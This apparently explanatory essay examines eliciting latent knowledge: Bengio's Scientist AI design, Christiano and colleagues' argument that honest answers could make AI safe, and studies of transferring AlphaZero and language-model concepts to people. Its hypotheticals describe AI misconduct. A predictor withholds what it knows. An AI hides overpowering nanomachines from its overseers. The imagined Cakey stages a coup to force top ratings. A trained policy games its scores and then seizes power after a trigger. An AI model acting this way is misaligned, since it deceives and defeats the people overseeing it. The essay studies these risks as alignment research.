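Here z is one assignment of true or false to the latent statements. There are usually too many assignments to sum over, so the system averages over a random sample of them. It can return the statements with the answer so that the owner can inspect the reasoning.

Whenever a record says that somebody claimed x, the Explainer has to include x itself among the latent statements. Training then adjusts the probability of x according to how well it helps explain the records. For example, suppose three people look into the vault separately, each reports correctly 95% of the time, and the diamond is there half the time. A predictor that treats their reports as unrelated gives a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, to all three saying that the diamond is there. With the latent statement "the diamond is in the vault", the probability is

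0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.43

If all three witnesses agree on ten occasions, the predictor with the latent statement gives their reports more than 200,000 times as much probability as the one without it. A predictor could also learn how often each pair of witnesses agrees. But 100 witnesses make 4,950 pairs, while connecting each witness to one fact about the diamond takes only 100 links.

Bengio and colleagues therefore expect latent facts to be central to the explanations that fit the data best. They list this as an assumption and suggest testing it in any real implementation.

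### What Proposition 4.16 establishes

In their reply to the ELK problem, Bengio and colleagues cite Proposition 4.16 to support the claim that the predictor can understand questions that were not in its training data. The proposition concerns a *confidence classifier*, which outputs "true" if a probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. It applies to statements about observable matters whose truth follows from the data. The predictor's verdicts on these statements approach those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, given enough data and computation.

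The proof has two steps:

1. The training objective is zero only if the predictor matches Pₙ on every question in a fixed collection, so with enough computation the predictor approaches Pₙ.
2. As informative records accumulate, Pₙ approaches the posterior for unlimited data.

A question can be new in the sense that nobody ever wrote down the answer. For example, if the data establish that the diamond was in the vault on Monday and that nothing left the vault before Friday, the predictor should eventually classify "the diamond was in the vault on Wednesday" as true.

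The objective already covers the whole collection of questions, so the proof doesn't show that a network trained on some questions will answer others correctly. This differs greatly from ARC's setting, where the human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss, because here a human simulator that differs from the posterior on even one question has a higher loss than the ideal predictor. The hard part is now constructing and minimising such an objective, and the proposition assumes that developers can do both.

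As Bengio and colleagues point out, most statements also don't follow from the data with certainty. If the records fit both a theft and no theft, the proposition doesn't apply to the diamond. The researchers therefore turn to statements such as "the posterior probability that the diamond is in the vault is below 20%". This is a mathematical statement about the data, so it is either true or false, and one could in principle deduce which, though doing so could take an enormous amount of computation.

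### The cost in predictive power

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can assign probabilities to statements without losing any of the predictive power of a language model. Suppose a log entry begins "The diamond is". One statement is that the next word is "safe", another is that it is "gone", and so on. The probabilities of these statements are the same as those a language model would give for the next word. Statements can also contain mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. No one has tested whether training can preserve this predictive power in practice.

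*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages are inadequate for describing the concepts inside models, and that people need new words for them. In Scientist AI, code could define such a word, but the owner might not understand the definition.

The argument about next words seems to show that statements can express the predictions, but it doesn't show that a chain of readable statements can replace the computation behind them. Scientist AI doesn't require such a replacement, because a neural network still computes each probability, and its activations need not correspond to sentences. The design can therefore keep its predictive power, but the activations can also contain knowledge that the statements don't express.

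### Knowledge that never reaches the statements

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that no statement expresses, and say that they have not fully resolved ELK. Their main reply is that the stated reasoning has to constrain the predictor's probabilities. For example, if the predictor assigns 99% to "the camera is working" and 99% to the diamond being there if the camera is working, it must assign at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, to the diamond being there. If it assigns 30% instead, training penalises the inconsistency.

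This should catch many explanations that don't support their conclusions. But an explanation can be consistent and still wrong about the theft if all its probabilities are the ones a sensible person would give. The penalty for inconsistency would then have no effect, and only the rest of the objective could move those probabilities away from human opinion.

Whether the AI counts as honest also depends on the definition. For Bengio and colleagues, an honest predictor approximates the posterior and does not choose its answers for their effects. Suppose the network has internally worked out that the diamond is gone but answers 50%. It has not made a confident false statement, and Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that such hidden knowledge doesn't violate their condition of *epistemic caution*. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, the AI would be honest only if its answer reflected its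 best guess, which is that the diamond was stolen. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie. An answer of 50% would at least give the owner a reason not to approve the plan.

They also argue that safety doesn't require a full solution to ELK, because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot requires 100 wrong safety judgments about each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors with a given training loss make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

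They assume independence only to give a sense of scale. It is a poor assumption for a human simulator, whose errors all have the same cause. Their theorem instead requires that dangerous predictors be rare at each level of loss and that training not make them much more common. A bias towards imitating people could violate the second condition. The theorem also doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, one of which is enough to lose the diamond.

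### Private meanings

If all the witnesses watch the same screen, "the screen shows a diamond" explains their agreement as well as "the diamond is in the vault" does. The predictor could then use the sentence about the vault to mean that the screen shows a diamond. An NLA's two models can develop similar private conventions, except that here the words would label a variable used in forecasting.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also have to fit many other contexts, including translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by people who never saw the screen. A variable that meant one thing in the guard's log and another in a jeweller's receipt would take longer to describe and would explain the data less well. Direct measurements also help, because if the predictor forecasts an instrument's reading better than people can, its factual statements must differ from human opinion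 at least about that reading. This gives Scientist AI an advantage over ARC's reporter, which learned only from people's answers.

A harder case is a private meaning that applies everywhere. Suppose the AI came to use "x is true" to mean "well-informed people would conclude x, unless an instrument directly measures otherwise". This meaning works in every language and on every subject, and it produces few contradictions because well-informed people mostly avoid them. It differs from the ordinary meaning only where people are wrong and no measurement exposes the mistake, which is where the owner needs help. Training may still favor the ordinary meaning because it gives a simpler account of the world, in which diamonds stay where they are whatever anyone thinks. But this relies on an uncertain assumption about what is simple for the AI to learn, as did the penalties on the reporter.

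Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat ambiguity as uncertainty when the evidence leaves a meaning unclear. If the diamond might be gone under one reading, that reading would lower the probability that it is safe. They assume that a predictor with enough data and computation will do this, and they base their argument partly on how well existing language models understand language.

### What exists so far

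LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In late November 2026, no paper on LawZero's research page reported a trained Scientist AI predictor. NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July, and LawZero (2026) said it would use them to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

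*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the Explainer's kind of averaging on seven ordinary language models. Potash gave them problems such as judging a claim from several sources' reports and past accuracy. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful and if it was careless. Potash then compared the model's direct estimate for the claim with the average computed from its other estimates.

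On 90 problems, the two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors, so a gap is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. Where the gap was large, averaging the two usually gave a result closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but produced larger errors than the direct answer for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

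So the best models are already fairly consistent without Scientist AI's training, at least on short problems like these. But consistency doesn't show whether a model's answer gives the diamond's location or the guard's opinion of it. Bengio and colleagues propose more relevant tests, which use pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for somebody's claim. They suggest including subjects on which the training data contain mostly claims. Although they don't intend to build Scientist AI from an existing language model, they say fine-tuning one with their objective could provide early evidence. For ELK, the most useful pairs would be about events where everyone whose claims are in the training data was fooled, but the experimenters know what really happened.

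## Whether honest answers would make an AI safe

Suppose somebody solves the problem, and the vault's reporter becomes a perfect direct translator. Whenever the owner asks a plain question, the answer is the AI's honest best guess. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. The argument needs four premises:

1. People can reject every unacceptable plan by asking questions they already understand.
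2. Events that people can't understand endanger them only through effects that they can understand.
3. People who stay safe can leave harder questions, such as what the far future should be like, to their wiser future selves.
4. The AI does what the approved plans said it would do.

If all four hold, an AI that carries out only approved plans will keep people safe and in charge of their future. Christiano and colleagues argue for the first three but concede that honest answers don't guarantee the fourth.

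### Plain questions and hard cases

The first premise needs only narrow elicitation, so the reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. As long as things are going well, people are clearly safe. If it is debatable whether they are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and the owner can reject the plan without an exact answer.

The useful questions are mostly about causes. Suppose a forecast video shows contented people. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living as usual, and working cameras recorded it. But the images could also come from a hacked data feed, a moving picture held up to the lens, lifelike robots, actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the video looks normal only because someone made it look that way. A moving picture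 held up to the lens, for example, could have shown almost anything else. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe the others and can simply warn that the video looks normal "for reasons beyond your understanding".

Christiano and colleagues work through several cases where the right answer is less obvious. In one, the AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the right answer is yes, even though the AI's world-model may contain no lasting objects. If somebody swapped the chair for an identical one, a plain yes is wrong, because the chair now looks the same for a different reason. A plain yes is also wrong if somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. Philosophers may disagree about whether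 the result is "the same" chair, but the reporter must not say that nothing happened to it.

In the next case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people asking believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. The right answer is that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list instead, the right answer would be that there was no miasma, even though the pattern looks the same. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method for failing here, since the theory of miasma is too vague to give clear answers. They don't discuss the risk that a person who hears that miasma was present will open the windows and go on shaking hands, because even the best available translation can leave people with a bad theory.

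The strawberry case is harder. Somebody asks the AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and it assembles one from atoms. Whether the result is really a strawberry has no right answer, because nobody has ever had to decide which arrangements of atoms count as one, so the reporter need not say. But it should say clearly where the object came from. If it came from a process that people have no concepts for, the right answer is something like "the atoms happened to come together" or "something beyond your understanding happened". If somebody picked it from a plant, the reporter should say so. The person can then ask where the plant came from, and the seed before it, until they reach a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual and was therefore certainly a strawberry plant.

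The last case shows how much the reporter may leave out. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven because tiny robots in his brain nudged a neuron. The reporter may say the choice was random, since people have no better explanation of such choices. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's hollowed-out brain produces the word "Paris", the reporter would be wrong to say he learned it at school, because people do have that explanation for such answers and here it is false.

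Asking about causes also helps with the dog that a surgical robot turned into its own mirror image. The owner only needs to ask whether the dog looks healthy for the usual reasons, and doesn't need to notice that "healthy" has become ambiguous. But an owner who strictly insisted on the usual reasons would also reject many harmless plans, including some cures that work in ways nobody understands.

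A more ordinary weakness of the first premise is that honest answers can be mistaken. Suppose the search considers a million plans that would lose the diamond, and the predictor is honestly wrong about one in 100,000 of them. Ten then pass the screening. If they happen to be cheaper or quicker than the plans that work, the search will choose one of them. The owner therefore needs a predictor that is very accurate on the plans a powerful search finds.

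### The tiny machines

Before the ARC report, Christiano raised a problem that even a correct translation would have. The correspondence c discards whatever people have no concept for. Suppose the AI's plan involves building tiny machines of a kind nobody has imagined. When the plan is translated into human terms, people go about their lives and make their own decisions. But in the AI's own world-model, the machines could overpower everyone, and computers made from them are already steering events. If the owner asks whether people are in control, the reporter may answer yes, because c has discarded all the evidence that they aren't.

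Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he came to think it probably isn't, though he was not confident. His reply is the second premise, that the machines must eventually change something people have concepts for in order to do harm, which gives people a chance to catch them.

In his example, the machines bias events in the brain that people take to be random, so that humanity ends up wanting to make paperclips. People might detect this by looking at many events together. Suppose the machines raise the chance of a paperclip-friendly outcome from 50% to 51% each time. Over 100 events, that adds one such outcome on average, while chance alone typically moves the total by about five. Over a million events, it adds 10,000, while chance typically moves the total by about 500. No single event would look suspicious, but the total could hardly be an accident. People could conclude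 that something was interfering with them, even if they didn't know how.

People would have to know to count paperclips, though. A million small events could be biased toward any of countless outcomes, and only somebody who understands the machines' purpose would know which to check. Christiano answers that an AI able to cause or prevent this trouble must be reasoning abstractly about long-term effects, and the reporter could translate that reasoning. If the computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, their computation needs translating too. His reply therefore assumes that the reasoning of every system that plans can be translated honestly, including any system that the AI builds and people can't see.

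Timing is the other weak point. Machines that could overpower people but haven't yet done so have changed nothing that anyone would notice. If the predictor looks only a month ahead, the reporter can honestly forecast a month of safety, and the effect that people can understand may come too late for anyone to do anything about it. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation would not report neurons full of idle machines, and they hope to deal with such cases through the third premise.

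### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

"How good would the results of this plan be?" is not a narrow question. Over the long run, the answer might depend on whether some alien form of life matters morally, and nobody today may have the concepts to decide that. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people judge only what they can judge now, which is whom to trust with the decision:

1. Each action the AI is considering leads to a different version of a person tomorrow. The person asks plain questions about what happens to each version over the next 24 hours and picks the one they would most like to decide for them. Call this delegate H₁.
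2. H₁ picks a delegate, H₂, from all the possible people the AI is considering. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts the choice.
3. H₂ picks H₃, and so on down a long chain.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

For example, suppose locking the door tonight leads to a version of you who had dinner, and leaving it open leads to one who missed a meal. You would probably choose the first. Each choice is this simple, but later delegates have had longer to learn and think, so they can judge things that you can't. A delegate may also pick another person or even a machine as the next delegate.

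For Christiano and colleagues, the AI only has to realise that the people at the far end of this chain, whatever they want, will be unhappy to find themselves dead or powerless. It doesn't have to predict what they will want. It should keep people safe, gain influence that they can later use for any purpose, and wait for them to make up their minds. A hostile AI would have to plan in much the same way for its own future copies, so an equally capable friendly one should be able to do so too. This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy doesn't interfere with gaining influence, and that people are content for AI to do little more than the basics in the meantime. It also means building an AI that accumulates power, so the fourth premise matters a great deal.

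Small errors could add up along the chain. If each daily step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of getting through 10,000 days (about 27 years) without one is about 37%. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already live with this risk, since what they do today shapes who will be deciding tomorrow, and that careful people can stay careful. That is a fair answer as long as the AI doesn't greatly speed up how people change.

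Manipulation is a more specific threat. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. You watch it, notice nothing, and five years later devote your life to making paperclips. Narrow questions can't expose this, because nothing happened that you would recognise as wrong. The proposed defence relies on such results being rare. Suppose you could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. Your later self would rate a world full of paperclips 10 out of 10 after watching the marketer's advertisement, but 1 out of 10 after watching any of the others. If the AI uses the average rating, the paperclip world scores 1.009, so the marketer gains almost nothing.

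Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own rule. If people slowly lost their minds in any atmosphere slightly different from the one they evolved in, most possible atmospheres would lead to madness, and the average would favour the conclusions of the mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore make an exception for conditions close to those people are adapted to. The rule also requires the AI to say what people would have concluded if things had gone differently, including if an adversary had acted differently. They think it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after somebody solved narrow elicitation. The third premise is best seen as a research proposal.

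An AI might also find it easier to make future people pleased with its work than to do the work well. To remove this incentive, the report proposes having people who don't live in a possible future evaluate it, so that the AI gains nothing by winning over the people who do.

### When human concepts run out

Some alignment researchers think human concepts have a more basic problem than a few gaps. They argue that any mind capable of overpowering humanity would have to do a lot of novel thinking, and that for its honest answers to make it safe, words such as "harm" and "control" would have to keep their meaning in that thinking.

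Honest answers might not make an AI safe. For example, an AI that models everything as quantum fields might learn to predict whether a certain philosopher approves of its actions. While the philosopher is there to be asked, the AI might get every answer right by tracking the sound waves in one part of the room. When the philosopher leaves, the AI still has something that it treats as approval, but this no longer has anything to do with the philosopher's opinions. Sceptics point out that an AI trained on a lot of human writing would constantly practise working out people's opinions from whatever it uses to represent them, so it would be odd for it to settle on sound waves.

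Others reply that people can care only about what they can comprehend, so their concerns should be expressible as familiar properties of unfamiliar things. For example, the owner wants the diamond to stay in the vault, whatever diamonds turn out to be made of. The doubters answer that someone must still find the diamond in the AI's model, which is the original problem. Honest translation would solve that problem for diamonds, but it is less clear what it would solve for "control", since people disagree about what the word means even in familiar cases.

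Chess offers some evidence on how much a machine's concepts differ from ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examined a program that taught itself chess without human games, and found that its network still represented many human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Human concepts may be easiest to find in the parts of a network that matter least to its decisions, though the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

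Translation into existing concepts is not the only option. People could learn the AI's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four grandmasters, all of them current or former holders of world championship titles. They began by looking for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered:

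minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at move t of the chosen line and of a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps most of those numbers at zero, so v is more likely to represent a single idea.

Many such directions are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on some example positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

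Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and finally attempted new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
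| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

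The evidence is thin, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge by calling the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers could have checked this by training some grandmasters on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, as they did with the AI students.

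None of the grandmasters received a definition, and the researchers doubted that the concepts could be put into words without oversimplifying them. Less expert learners may need a definition. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a machine had learned. The paper proposes judging an AI's teaching by whether its students can solve problems they couldn't solve before. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a similar test, in which a person discusses a concept with the model and then predicts how the model will apply it to new cases. An owner could use this test without having to trust what the AI says.

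If a concept has no adequate definition in ordinary words, people can coin a new word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for this, but notes that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. A good new word must be general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, showed how to add such a word to a language model. They gave the model a new vocabulary entry and trained only that entry, on examples of the concept. Different words could make the model flatter the user, give wrong answers or write at a certain length. When they asked the model what a word meant, it often gave a usable description. To check a description, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and saw whether it had the same effect.

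Some descriptions passed this check and still made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a word that stood for one-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for "a lack answer" did make its replies much shorter. This is a small version of the private code that worried ARC, since the English works on the machine but a person would learn nothing from it. The named concepts, such as flattery, were also ones that people already had. Naming a concept that only the machine has would be a harder test.

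Teaching could show the vault's owner that a camera's memory can be corrupted through its transistors, so the owner would know to ask about it. But the chess study kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples, and a dangerous plan might depend on a concept that this filter would remove.

### Whether the AI follows the plan

In the vault, the fourth premise is true almost by design, because the building carries out exactly the actions the owner approved. In many AI systems, training instead produces a *policy*, a network that goes directly from observations to actions. Honest answers affect the policy only by improving the scores it gets in training.

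Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Cakey, an imaginary AI trained to bake delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes 10 out of 10. The report's remedy has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake as well as Cakey.
2. Use a solution to ELK to translate the world-model behind those instructions into human concepts, so that people know what the baking does to the world.
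3. Have people score predicted futures by whether everyone is safe and free to decide what comes next.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

Even if an honest reporter makes every training score accurate, the new AI may have learned to earn good scores as a means to some other goal. It would then behave well as long as that served this goal, and seize power when it no longer did. Christiano and colleagues say that their procedure would not remove this risk.

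The owner could keep questioning the AI after training, since the ELK problem applies to policies as well as to predictors. Suppose the reporter reads the policy's internal state before every action and can block anything that would lead to a theft. This would be a strong safeguard, but it could fail if the policy would turn on its owner only after seeing a particular signal and doesn't foresee this. The day before the signal, the honest answer would be that no theft is coming, so the reporter would have to be quick enough to stop the theft on the day itself. Christiano and colleagues also hope that a solution to ELK would help directly with bad motives. Both problems require a training method that selects an honest network over another that scores just as well. This is a reason to expect methods for one to carry over to the other, but nobody has such a method yet.

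*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is much more optimistic, arguing that complete access to an AI's world-model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the AI's goals and plans stayed unreadable. Developers could keep only the world-model and train a new policy on top of it, or write a search procedure for it by hand. Discarding the old policy would also remove any bad motives. The replacement would need a target, and developers might find a suitable concept already in the world-model, such as what people value or what somebody means by an instruction.

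This would deal with the fourth premise, but it requires far more than a reporter that answers questions. Developers would have to find concepts inside the network, edit them, and connect new machinery to them. According to the essay, this should be feasible because every other part of the AI has to use the world-model, which should push it towards a consistent format. The essay acknowledges that evidence from existing language models suggests otherwise. When researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. The essay suggests that a unified world-model may appear only in more capable systems. If it doesn't appear, developers may be unable to separate what an AI knows from what it is disposed to do, and some of the old motives could survive in the part they keep.
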